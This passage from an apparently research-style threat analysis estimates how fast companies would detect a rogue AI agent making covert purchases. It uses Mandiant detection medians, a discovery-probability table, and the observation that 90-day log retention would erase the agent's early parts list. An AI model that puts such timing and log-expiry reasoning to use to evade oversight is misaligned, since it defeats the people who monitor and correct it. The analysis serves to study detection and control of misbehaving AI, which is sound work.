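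It is uncertain whether companies would notice improper purchases sooner than intrusions. A purchase leaves evidence in the form of a card charge and a delivery, but few companies employ anyone to look for surplus goods, while OpenAI and Hugging Face employ people specifically to look for intruders. The incidents also come from two AI developers and their victims, so they are a small and unusual sample.

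### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Larger samples exist for intrusions in general. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. The median was nine days in those cases and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to a summary on longform.social.

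If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of m days would imply a chance of

1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup>

within t days. The table applies this to one parcel and to the whole server plan.

| Type of case | Median | Chance of discovery in 5 days | Chance of discovery in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation noticed first | 9 days | 32% | Almost 100% |
| All cases | 14 days | 22% | Almost 100% |
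| An outsider gave notice | 25 days | 13% | 99% |
| Espionage, North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 3% | 64% |

The IT workers are the closest match to the server agent. They have a real account, a real job and the employer's permission to be there, and they do better the longer they go unnoticed. Their implied detection rate is nearly 0.6 percent a day, which is considerably worse for the patient planner than the 0.1 percent at the inattentive companies in the earlier tables. At the higher rate, a five-day delay would expose about one fan in 35, while the 180-day plan would more likely than not be discovered before it finished.

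The figures probably make defenders look faster than they are. They include only intrusions that somebody found and that Mandiant then investigated. Ransomware gangs, who account for 13 percent of the cases, reveal themselves when they demand money, so some of the quick discoveries were not the victim's own detection. The figures also exclude the time it takes to respond after discovery.

Discovery seems to have become faster over the past decade, although the evidence is rough. In the incidents up to 2016 that Farhang and Grossklags studied, only 33 percent of victims had discovered the breach within 60 days and about 72 percent within 198 days. The median was therefore between 60 and 198 days, well above Mandiant's median of 14. Their average of 198 days is not comparable with Mandiant's median, because a few very long cases can pull an average up. The two samples also cover different kinds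 of organisation, which may account for part of the difference.

A watcher that discovers a slow plan late also needs records that go back far enough. Kutscher warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, while some intruders stay for nearly 400 days. If the company with the server agent kept its logs for 90 days and looked on day 180, it would find entries for only the last 19 of the 40 orders. The card statements would still show all 40 payments, but the parts list that explained them, which the agent wrote in the first week, would have been deleted about three months earlier.
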